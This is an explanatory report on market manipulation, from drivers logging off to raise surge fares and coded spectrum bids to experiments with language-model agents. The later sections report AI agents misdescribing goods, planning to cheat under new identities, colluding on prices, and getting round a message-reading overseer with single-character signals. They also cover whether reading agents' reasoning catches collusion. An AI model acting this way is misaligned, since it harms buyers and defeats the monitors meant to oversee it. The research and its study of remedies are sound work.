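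Suppose 20 drivers are waiting, 15 passengers want a ride and the normal fare is $20. If all the drivers stay logged on, they earn $300 in total, an average of $15 each. If they all log off, the fare rises to $30 and three passengers give up, but the other twelve pay $360, or $18 per driver. Logging off together earns the drivers more as long as more than ten passengers will pay the $30 fare.

Each driver is also tempted to cheat the group. One who stays logged on could take the first passenger and earn a certain $20 instead of an average of $18. If the fare rose to $35 and twelve passengers stayed, the average would be $21 and the temptation would disappear. Drivers who wait in the same car park every night can also see who is cheating, which makes their agreement much easier to keep than one among strangers spread over a city.

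Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous Supply Shortages from Dynamic Pricing in On-Demand Mobility*, modelled this choice as a game and worked out the conditions under which drivers do better by withholding rides. They then looked for signs of withholding in fare data from 137 locations around the world. Their method separates rapid price changes from slow ones, which follow the daily rise and fall of demand. A short burst of high prices that demand doesn't explain may point to an artificial shortage. They found price patterns characteristic of such shortages at Reagan National, where reporters had seen the log-offs, and at some other locations.

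I would be wrong to treat those other locations as proven cases.

The fare data do not record which drivers logged off, and a downpour or a late train can produce a similar spike in fares. Neither WJLA nor Schröder and colleagues measured how much passengers overpaid in total.

Uber told WJLA that the behaviour was neither widespread nor permitted and that it had technical safeguards against it, but it published no data that would let anyone check. It has also changed drivers' surge pay in many cities from a multiple of the normal fare to a fixed extra amount. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2022), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, show that this reduces drivers' incentive to turn down some trips and wait for better ones. Drivers can still gain by logging off together, as the example with a fixed $10 increase shows.

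The firm could instead raise fares only after a shortage has lasted several minutes, or keep counting drivers who have just left. Either change would make log-offs less profitable, but fares would respond more slowly to real shortages. A single owner of many driverless taxis would need no agreement, since it could hold back some of its own cars.

### Messages hidden in spectrum bids

Spectrum auctions left much better records. From 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold radio licences for many regions at once, in rounds. After each round it published every bid and the bidder's name, and the auction stayed open until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Publishing the bids helped bidders judge what the licences were worth, but it also let them send each other messages.

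The best-known case comes from an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. US West and a smaller firm, McLeod, were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. Most bids in the auction were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been about to win and in which US West had shown no earlier interest. US West used the last three digits to signal that it was retaliating for McLeod's bids on Rochester. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester and won back the Iowa licences at higher prices.

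The threat cost US West nothing because McLeod outbid it in Iowa. If McLeod had stopped bidding there, US West would have been left with two licences it didn't want.

Cramton and Schwartz (2002), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched the whole auction for coded digits and for retaliation of this kind. Only six of the 153 bidders used these tactics regularly. Those six won 476 of the 1,479 licences, covering about 40% of the population-weighted spectrum on offer, and paid significantly less than other bidders for comparable licences. This is consistent with successful intimidation, although firms that signal may differ from others in ways that also affect what they pay.

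The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a short list of preset amounts, which left no spare digits. The Justice Department sued three bidders and settled with them in 1998. The FCC also proposed a fine of $650,000 for one of the three, Mercury PCS, but later withdrew it. For a large auction in 2008, the FCC also hid the bidders' identities until the end, so that a firm could not easily tell whom to punish.

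Preset bid amounts stop bidders from using digits as a code, but bidders can still send messages through their bids. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) describes a 1999 German auction of ten blocks of spectrum, in which any new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Raising 18.18 by 10% gives almost exactly 20. T-Mobile understood this as an offer to split the blocks equally and bid 20 million on the cheaper five. The auction ended after two rounds. T-Mobile's managers said there had been no agreement, but that Mannesmann's first bid was a clear offer.

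A junction or airspace system would give bidders more chances to do this. Each request contains an arrival time and a speed as well as a bid, and the last decimal places of the arrival time could identify a car's owner without affecting the crossing. The operator could round the numbers, as the FCC in effect did. But the same owners would meet thousands of times a day, and software could learn to interpret patterns in bids that contain no code.

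### Telling manipulation from ordinary behaviour

Investigators caught the clearest cases because the participants were careless or had no reason to hide. An airline ran flights without selling tickets, drivers explained their method to a reporter, and US West put a market number in a published bid. More careful participants would have been harder to catch, so the known cases probably understate how common manipulation is and may give a misleading idea of its usual form.

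Better records would help with some of this. For each suspicious pattern, the table gives an innocent explanation and a comparison that could help distinguish it from manipulation.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Useful comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An owner cancels many drone bookings | Bad weather or cancelled orders | Whether it books more when a rival is busy in the same area |
| An airline runs nearly empty flights | Cargo, or moving the aircraft | Whether many of its slot series end the season just above 80% use |
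| Drivers log off at the same time | The end of a shift | Whether the same drivers return minutes later at a higher fare |
| A firm bids on a rival's licence | A real interest in that region | Whether it stops once the rival withdraws elsewhere |

A change in the rules can provide stronger evidence than any of these patterns. When the EU raised its threshold from zero to 50% and then to 80%, flights that airlines ran only to keep slots should have increased at each step, while cargo flights should not have. But passengers were returning after the pandemic at the same time, which makes that comparison less clear. For a cleaner test, an operator could change the rule at only some airports or in only some blocks of airspace.

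Even complete flight logs would not reveal an agreement between firms to avoid each other's territory. If two drone companies each stayed out of the other's suburbs, neither would cancel a booking or delay the other's flights, and the system would report zero conflicts. Flytrex and Wing serve overlapping areas, so their record doesn't fit that pattern. For two firms whose areas never overlapped, an investigator would have to explain why one of them had turned down profitable customers, and flight logs don't include the customers a firm chose not to serve.

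## Experiments on AI agents' honesty and efficiency in markets

AI agents already shop and make bookings for millions of people. In September, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent that works on its user's goals without waiting for each instruction. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rival agents, called dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan.

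Most of the tasks these companies describe are errands, such as ordering groceries, and a purchase record doesn't show what the user really wanted. In an experiment, researchers can set each agent's preferences, so they know whether the agent reported them honestly and whether a better outcome was available.

A market of agents can fail for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies:

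- The rules reward lying. To test for this, researchers can change the rules and keep the same agents.
- The rules are sound, but the agents bargain badly. Here the test is to keep the rules and swap the agents.
- The agents don't represent their principals well, because they misunderstood them or because the principals misled them. Detecting this requires a comparison with what the principals actually want.

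### Lying to one's own agent

A user can have good reason to mislead their own agent. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied software that bids for its users in a long series of auctions. Each user tells an agent what the item is worth, and the agent learns from experience which bids pay. An agent's regret is the extra profit it would have made by always placing the single best bid. A regret-minimizing agent drives its average regret towards zero as it learns. Kolumbus and Nisan cite evidence that bids in online advertising auctions largely fit this pattern.

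They found that users can gain by misreporting to their own agents in a second-price auction, even though bidding one's true value is best in any single round.

Suppose A and B compete thousands of times for the same kind of slot, worth 10 cents to A and 8 cents to B. If both tell their agents the truth, A's agent learns to bid above 8 and wins every time. B's agent earns nothing whether it bids 8 or 2, so it has no reason to settle on 8. If its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 8, A pays 4 cents on average.

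Now suppose B tells its agent that the slot is worth 12 cents. B's agent learns to bid above 10 and wins, so A's agent has no reason to prefer one losing bid to another. If A's agent spreads its bids evenly between 0 and 10, B pays 5 cents on average for a slot actually worth 8. The table shows the results in cents per round.

| Auction | A tells its agent | B tells its agent | Winner | Average price | A's gain | B's gain |
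| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price | 10 | 8 | A | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Second-price | 10 | 12 | B | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| First-price | 10 | 8 | A | about 8 | 2 | 0 |
| First-price | 10 | 12 | B | about 10 | 0 | −2 |

The even spread is a simplification, but low prices also occur without it. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) notes that regret-minimizing agents in second-price auctions bring the auctioneer less revenue than truthful bids would. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent B's lie because it takes the rival's bid in each round as given, but B's report to its agent changes what A's agent learns to bid in later rounds.

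A can respond by claiming an even higher value. But if B has already claimed 20, A would have to pay about 10 cents on average to win, which is all the slot is worth to A. B then keeps a slot that A values more.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, which changes what the agents learn. If A's agent kept winning with bids below 8, B's agent could profit by bidding slightly more, so A's agent has to bid about 8. If B claims 12, its agent wins at about 10 and B loses money. Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that each user's best choice is to tell the agent their true value, whatever the other users do. People who bid for themselves under this rule have to bid below their true value, but the agent learns to do that for them.

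Payments between agents are another way to manipulate the second-price auction. A could offer B's agent a tiny sum for each round it bids zero. B's agent earns nothing when it bids higher and loses, so it learns to take the payment, and A gets the slot almost free. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* proves that the second-price auction is always open to such payments when the two highest values differ.

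These results concern algorithms that adjust a number after each round. Language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, also take the rules as input and may have been trained on the relevant theory, so they could behave quite differently.

### Honest rankings and the Boston mechanism

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested language models in markets without prices. Five agents, such as job seekers, had to pair up with five others, such as companies. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave each agent its true ranking of possible partners in the prompt. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, matching rule, set of preferences and scenario. All agents could see everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies much easier to find than at a road junction.

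In most of these markets, job seekers submitted a ranking and a program worked out the matches. Honesty is safe under deferred acceptance, where a company holds the best application so far but drops it if a better one arrives. Honesty can hurt a job seeker under the Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools once used, because every acceptance is final.

Suppose Ana's first choice is company X and her second is Y. X prefers Ben to Ana, and Ben also ranks X first. Y prefers Ana to Cara, but Cara ranks Y first. Under the Boston mechanism, Y has already hired Cara by the time X turns Ana down. Ana would have got the job at Y if she had ranked it first. Under deferred acceptance, Y drops Cara when Ana applies, so Ana loses nothing by being honest. Unlike the Boston mechanism, deferred acceptance is strategyproof for the side that applies.

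The comparison also includes three other rules. An "efficiency-adjusted" version of deferred acceptance gives applicants better matches but lets them benefit from some lies. In a random-order rule, applicants take turns picking from what is left. In top trading cycles, applicants swap the priorities they hold at different companies. The table shows how often applicants reported their true ranking.

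| Rule | Strategyproof for applicants? | Language models | People in earlier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |

The figures for both versions of deferred acceptance come from two sets of preferences under which the adjusted version can reward lying. For these two rules, Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions from an experiment with people, so the comparison with people is fairly close, but the other comparisons are looser.

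The models were honest far less often under the Boston mechanism than under any other rule. Agents that misreported their preferences usually got a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. This is a failure of the rule, since the same models were almost always honest under deferred acceptance and the random-order rule, where lying can't help. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets of language models may need stricter guarantees of strategyproofness than markets of people, who often miss chances to gain by lying.

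The results for top trading cycles suggest that the agents failed instead. No applicant can gain by lying under this rule, yet Gemini misreported more often than it did under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where lying sometimes pays off. GPT-5.2 misreported more often under the efficiency-adjusted rule. In some job-market trials, the misreports reduced the share of efficient outcomes to below half. Many lies under the efficiency-adjusted rule also backfired. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rules or tried to be too clever.

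The agents may have been honest so often partly because they already knew the mechanism. In their written reasoning, they sometimes named it and the best strategy, although neither was in the prompts. Deferred acceptance has been in textbooks for decades. A new payment rule for a junction, such as the online payment of Rey and colleagues, would be much less familiar, and an agent would have to work out that honesty is the best strategy.

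The wording also affected honesty. The researchers described the same preferences in three settings, a job market, high-school admissions and nursery-school admissions. GPT-5.2 was less honest in the job market than in the other two, even though the best strategy was identical. Perhaps text about job hunting contains more tactical advice than text about nursery places.

Hoshino and colleagues also let the agents, who knew everyone's preferences, negotiate freely for up to 30 rounds. A matching is stable if no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than their current partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Free negotiation produced one in at most 60% of trials in any setting when the program paired negotiators at random in each round. Results were better when job seekers chose whom to approach, and in a few settings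 nearly every matching was stable.

### Traders that hold out for one more cent

Stock exchanges use double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and trade when a bid meets an asking price. Traders can gain by holding out for a better price, so these auctions aren't strategyproof. In a 1962 experiment, the economist Vernon Smith showed that groups of people still end up close to the efficient result.

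In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models. Eleven buyers had maximum prices from $0.75 to $3.25, and eleven sellers had minimum prices over the same range. Each trader had access only to its own limit. Supply meets demand at $2.00 with six trades, and the traders can gain at most a combined $7.50 in a round. Five trades are enough to reach that maximum, because the sixth is between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00 and so adds no gain.

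All the traders in a market used the same model. Each market ran for five rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times per model. The table compares the first and last rounds. Price dispersion measures how far prices typically lay from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Mean price, round 5 | Price dispersion, rounds 1 → 5 | Efficiency, rounds 1 → 5 |
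| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | not given |

By the last round, people traded within about 7 cents of the efficient price. Prices were typically 23 cents away among GPT-5.4 mini traders, the most consistent of the models, and 56 cents away among Gemini traders. The human figures come from a single market, so small differences may be due to chance, but these gaps are large.

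The least capable of the three models thus produced the most efficient market. Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of model size, but the experiment does show that a more capable model doesn't necessarily make a market work better.

GPT-5.4 did badly mainly because it didn't compromise. Most traders improved on the best offer by a single cent, which protects their profit if a trade happens. If the best bid is $1 and the best asking price is $3, closing the gap takes 200 of these steps, and the 22 traders shared at most 300 turns per round. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap had almost closed, and many rounds ended before then. In its worst round, it left an average of $4.80 of the $7.50 unclaimed.

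Struski and colleagues agree that more turns might have led to more trades, but they point out that slowness is itself a drawback. That would be especially true in traffic. At a junction that clears bids every second, two agents still negotiating over the last cent would both be stuck waiting.

Gemini accepted gaps of about 50 cents on average, so stubbornness explains its results less well. Quick trades can also waste gains, for example when an expensive seller sells to a buyer whom a cheaper seller could have served.

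The prompt may account for some of the holding out. It instructed buyers to buy at the lowest possible price, sellers to sell at the highest, and both to maximise profit, but it didn't explain how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading at all. It also mentioned a limit on orders without specifying it. A user who says "get me the best price" could cause the same problem by accident. Changing only the instruction about price would be an easy way to test whether the fault lies with the model or its instructions.

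Some of the agents' mistakes also favoured one side. Among GPT-5.4 mini traders, more than 90% of sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of buyers' improvements exceeded 25 cents. Prices stayed above $2.00 throughout, even though buyers and sellers faced mirror-image conditions and used the same model. A person represented by a buying agent would have paid more because the model behaves differently in that role. Such prices could look like evidence that agents were raising prices together, but bad bargaining could also produce them.

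GPT-5.4 had another weakness. When the other side made the first offer, its agents almost always opened at their own limit, whether they were buying or selling. For example, a buyer willing to pay up to $2.75 would start by offering $2.75. The prompt said that this limit was private, and no rule required the agent to reveal it.

### Sellers that misdescribe their goods

In online shops, sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers find out only after paying. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a shop with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both sellers and buyers. Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. The platform set the prices, so sellers couldn't compete by charging less.

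In one version of the market, buyers could rely only on ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, a sum that the platform held and the seller lost if the advertisement proved false. The warrant was $8 for goods advertised as high quality. A buyer who suspected a lie paid $1 to challenge it.

| Seller's choice | Profit per sale |
| --- | --- |
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 |
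| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 |
| The same lie with a warrant, after a successful challenge | −$2 |

Lying is the most profitable choice in any single sale if nobody challenges it, and it costs the buyer $4. With a warrant, a liar earns 6 − 8c dollars on average, where c is the chance of a challenge. Lying therefore earns less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale when c is above one quarter. Buyers have a good reason to challenge, because a successful challenge earns them $7 after the fee.

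An average run had about 46 deceptive sales out of 357 (13%) with ratings alone, and 14 out of 462 (3%) with warrants available. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and the total benefit to buyers nearly doubled. The model stayed the same, so the change in the rules explains the improvement. But a seller can avoid the penalty by offering no warrant, so the rule also depends on buyers treating a missing warrant as a bad sign.

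Before the sellers acted, the researchers also asked them about their plans in the ratings-only market. Every seller intended to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 63% planned to return under a new identity after damaging their reputation, another form of the false-name problem. About 43% planned to cheat early, before the first ratings appeared.

These figures measure stated intentions, and asking about a loophole may itself suggest using it. The much lower share of deceptive sales is better evidence of what the sellers did. It also suggests that ratings had some effect, since a seller who thought only of the current sale would have lied every time.

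Lei and colleagues then sent the sellers messages about rising platform fees, financial distress or a price war. With warrants, deceptive sales fell to zero under the fee messages and one per run under the financial distress messages, compared with 7 to 10 per run under ratings alone. Warrants made little difference under the price-war messages, with 8.0 deceptive sales per run compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. The five runs in each condition varied so much that this difference may be due to chance.

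Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war weakens warrants by reducing the profit from honest sales. But the platform fixed prices in this market, so messages about a price war shouldn't have changed what a sale earned. The sellers may have responded to the messages themselves rather than to their payoffs. A rival could exploit that by sending alarming messages to other firms' agents.

The ratings-only results show a similar sensitivity. Deceptive sales fell from about 46 per run to fewer than 10 once sellers could message each other, even though the messages described financial pressure, which alone would be expected to increase cheating. Talking to other sellers may have mattered more than the content of the added messages, but no condition in the main comparison separates the two.

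### Acting for a real person

In all three experiments with language models, the researchers wrote the preferences into the prompt. An agent could ignore them or pursue them clumsily, but it didn't have to work out what a person wanted. These experiments therefore reveal little about how well agents represent real users.

Two other experiments come closer. Lei and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which language-model sellers dealt with human buyers. The sellers advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them, and warrants reduced the deception. The buyers were real people, but the agents weren't acting for them.

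Hoshino and colleagues describe a competition, run by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which AI agents negotiated with each other. Agents with a warm manner reached more agreements and left their counterparts more satisfied, but they won less money than agents with a dominant manner. Which agent is better depends on the user. Someone renegotiating with a long-standing supplier might give up some money for goodwill, while someone selling an old bicycle might just want the highest price.

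A better test would be to ask people what they want, let their agents bargain, and then show them the deals that were available. If a user preferred a deal other than the one their agent made, researchers could check whether the agent had misunderstood the user or bargained badly. They would also have to check that users were honest with their agents, since Kolumbus and Nisan show that users can benefit from exaggerating.

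Misunderstandings can cause harm even when everyone reports honestly and the operator correctly applies a strategyproof rule. In the junction example with delay costs of 10, 6 and 3 cents a second, suppose A's agent wrongly infers that A's time is worth 5 cents a second and reports that figure in good faith. A crosses second instead of first, and its combined cost of waiting and payment rises from 9 cents to 13. The total cost of waiting for all three vehicles rises from 12 cents to 16.

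Asking the user for approval can prevent some of these errors. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. That works for a refund, but a user can't approve each bid in an auction that closes every second. The user would have to approve a general instruction in advance, and the agent would have to interpret it correctly each time.

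The agent's behaviour may also change without the user noticing. Forlini reports that OpenAI now sends different tasks to different models to save computing power. None of the experiments tested the GPT-6 models that dots use, so the measured rates of honesty and efficiency may not apply to them. But the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini shows that a user could give the same instruction twice and get a quick deal from one model and no deal from another.

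## Experiments on collusion among AI agents

Bidding programs can keep the prices they pay low without communicating or making an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had simple programs bid against each other repeatedly using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. The programs settled on bids below the item's value to them in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions.

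The difference comes from what it costs to beat a low bid. In a first-price auction, the cheapest way to beat a bid of 1 cent is to bid 2 cents, so after a period of experimenting the programs can easily return to low bids. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 1 cent whether it bids 2 cents or 10, so a low winning bid has no advantage over a high one. First-price auctions became more competitive when the programs were also told the lowest bid that would have won.

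Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite pattern with regret-minimizing agents, which paid low prices in second-price auctions. An operator therefore can't tell which format resists collusion without knowing how the bidders learn.

Later work suggests that many learning programs end up competing, but slowly. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods, excluding Q-learning, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 rounds, which would take a week at a junction that clears bids every second. Language models, which can also talk to each other, can settle on high prices within a few hundred rounds.

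### Sellers that can send messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers. GPT-4.1 played every role in the main comparisons. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. In most versions of the experiment, each seller could also send one message per round to the other sellers.

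The last column of the table is the sellers' profit divided by their average margin, so it gives only a rough estimate of how many of the 150 possible trades took place.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
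| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

A second model scored the sellers' private plans, which showed more signs of coordination when the sellers could send messages. The effect on prices is less certain, because the margins of error overlap. The sellers seem to have gained nothing from coordinating. They asked for higher prices and sold less, and would have earned $1,500 if they had made every possible trade at $90.

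Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, everyone can trade at any price between $80 and $100, so tough bargaining alone could produce a price of $96.

The overseer was another model that read the sellers' messages. If it detected clear collusion, the program limited every seller to five characters per message for the rest of the session. Some sellers then tried to coordinate with single characters, such as a downward arrow. The average price still fell by about $4, a clearer effect than the messages themselves had. The sellers also knew they could lose their trading licences, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to that threat and how much to the message limit.

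That effect disappeared when the "CEO" sent sellers a message saying that management tracked the average price of their trades and that they would be "decommissioned" if their margins were too low. A seller judged on its average price has a reason to refuse low-priced sales whatever its rivals do, and restricting messages can't lower a price that each seller reaches on its own.

### Firms that hold back production

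In some markets, firms choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had agents running GPT-4, a 2023 model, choose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs. After each of 300 rounds, the agents saw total production, the price and their own results, but not the formulas behind them.

GPT-4 learned to produce the equilibrium amount in all three runs against a program that always produced that amount. It also reached equilibrium against a program that calculated the most profitable response to the previous round. But when two GPT-4 agents faced each other, they produced as little as half the equilibrium amount. Across nine runs, average prices ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price.

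Deshpande and Jacobson cite the agents' near-optimal investment choices as evidence that the agents deliberately held back from competing. This evidence is weak because the best investment was always the maximum allowed, which is much easier to find than the best level of production. GPT-4's success against the two programs is better evidence that it could have competed.

They then tested a remedy in a market of five firms with shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. When GPT-4 ran all five, prices averaged 12–32% above equilibrium. The smallest firm overproduced while the others limited their output, and its profit rose to more than twice the equilibrium level. Prices fell when a best-responding program replaced GPT-4 at the largest firm, and almost reached equilibrium when such programs ran the two largest. They ran each version only three times.

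A smaller example shows why this works. Two firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total production. If they compete, each produces 4 and earns 16, but if both limit production to 3, each earns 18. If a program runs one firm and chooses the most profitable response to a rival producing 3, it produces 4.5 and earns 20.25, while the rival's profit drops to 13.5. The rival can't reward the program for restraint, so it does better by producing more.

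Adopting the remedy lowers a firm's profit. Once both firms compete, the best-responding firm earns 16 instead of 18, so its owner is unlikely to volunteer. A regulator would have to impose the rule, in this case on firms with 60% of the market. The programs in the experiment also had the exact profit formula, which a real firm would have to estimate.

### What the agents can see

Bichler and colleagues tested how much collusion depends on how an owner sets up the agent. Two sellers offered the same product, which cost them 0.10 to supply. Buyers would pay up to 0.36 and always chose the cheaper seller, so a seller could nearly double its profit by undercutting the other by a tiny amount.

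In one version, Gemini 3 Flash set a price every round after seeing up to 100 rounds of history, including its rival's prices. Pairs of these agents kept prices high, leaving buyers with 15% of the gains from trade. In another version, the same model saw a summary of its own sales and profits. It chose how often to charge each price, and could change that choice only every 25 or 50 rounds. Buyers then kept 95% of the gains.

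To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a second market, where the sellers' products differed. Letting the model choose probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history removed about half of the increase above the competitive price.

An operator can control some of this information, as the FCC did when it hid bidders' identities. But hiding prices doesn't always keep them low. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices noticed that it was still selling at high prices, and raised its own after its rival did. The average price was 0.26, compared with 0.36 in a run where both agents could see each other's prices. Competition would have brought the average down to about 0.13 or less.

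Owners may adopt agents that use summaries even if they don't expect to collude. By undercutting four standard learning programs, these agents earned 71–72% of total profit.

A program that learns quickly can also bring down a high price. In one match, a program that used its rival's past prices stayed just below the language model's price and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and the price fell. This fits Deshpande and Jacobson's result, although here the program undercut its rival because doing so was profitable, and no regulator was needed.

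### Whether variety breaks collusion

Most of these experimental markets pair copies of the same model and give them the same instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that real markets are more varied and that this variety makes collusion hard to sustain.

Their argument starts from what a firm loses by cheating on its partner. If one firm undercuts, the other responds by competing in every later round. Collusion therefore lasts only if each firm gives the next round a weight of at least

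(profit from cheating − profit from colluding) ÷ (profit from cheating − profit from competing).

In the production example, a firm will cheat if the weight it gives the next round is below (20.25 − 18) ÷ (20.25 − 16), or 0.53. If its rival notices cheating only half the time, this threshold rises to 0.69. One impatient or poorly informed firm can therefore end collusion.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with pairs of sellers run by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with ten runs for each kind of pair. The competitive price was $1.47, and a price of $1.92 would have maximised the sellers' joint profit. The researchers repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. The table shows how far average prices were above or below the competitive price.

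| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| Both patient, told not to collude | not tested | −29% |

Pairing a DeepSeek seller with a Q-learning program also kept prices within 8% of the competitive level. But when a 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter one, the larger model set a high price, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

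The DeepSeek results support the argument, but the GPT-5-mini results support it much less, and "fragile" describes them poorly. Variety lowered GPT-5-mini's prices, but the mixed pairs still charged $2.00 and $2.09 on average, more than the $1.92 a monopolist would choose.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion fails with five sellers. They use the two-seller competitive price as the baseline throughout, although competition should lower prices as sellers are added. The last column below shows the increase recalculated using their demand formula for each number of sellers.

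| Patient DeepSeek sellers | Average price | Reported increase | Increase over the matching competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Adding sellers beyond the third lowers the price further, but with five sellers it is still well above the competitive price. The $1.51 is an average of the lowest price on offer at the end of each run, so the other sellers charged at least as much. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four Gemini agents all charged the maximum price from round 74 onward.

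How well variety among agents protects against collusion depends on how much their owners differ in patience, data and choice of supplier. Two delivery firms that plan to serve the same suburb for years will both be patient, and an auction that publishes every bid gives them the same data. They may also buy their agents from the same supplier.

The simplest remedy in these tests was a sentence telling the agents not to collude. With it, two patient GPT-5-mini sellers cut their average price from $2.31 to $1.04, just above their cost of $1. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may not want to add this instruction and regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

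### What an agent's reasoning reveals

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, and a regulator could sometimes catch collusion by reading it. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

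Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, studied whether such reasoning is a reliable guide to what drives a model's prices. They tested nine models in markets of two or three sellers over 300 rounds, with every seller in a market using the same model. They compared the influences each model reported with the price data. If a seller reported watching a rival, for example, the rival's past prices should have helped predict the seller's own.

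They scored collusion from 0 for competitive profits to 1 for monopoly profits. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. GPT-5's account of what influenced its prices matched the data best of all nine models, while Sonnet's was among the less accurate. Across the models, the accuracy of these accounts had no significant relationship with collusion, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

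An accurate explanation is therefore not evidence that an agent is competing. A seller can truthfully report that it watches its rival's price, but watching the price can support either undercutting or collusion. A monitor that checks only for false explanations would not flag GPT-5.

Reading the models' reasoning for intent is a different test, and its results are milder than the claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. The Claude models wrote openly about cooperating and priced accordingly, and Lee and Park say that a regulator could identify this from the reasoning alone. Mistral 7B earned slightly more than competitive profits without using any cooperative language, so a reader would have had nothing to flag, but its score of 0.18 is low enough that clumsy pricing could also explain the extra profit.

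Lee and Park conclude that regulators should check agents' prices as well as their reasoning. High prices alone don't prove collusion, however, since the GPT-5.4 mini traders in the double auction kept prices above equilibrium apparently by bargaining badly.

### Cheating that spreads among teammates

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses the same division to look for remedies.

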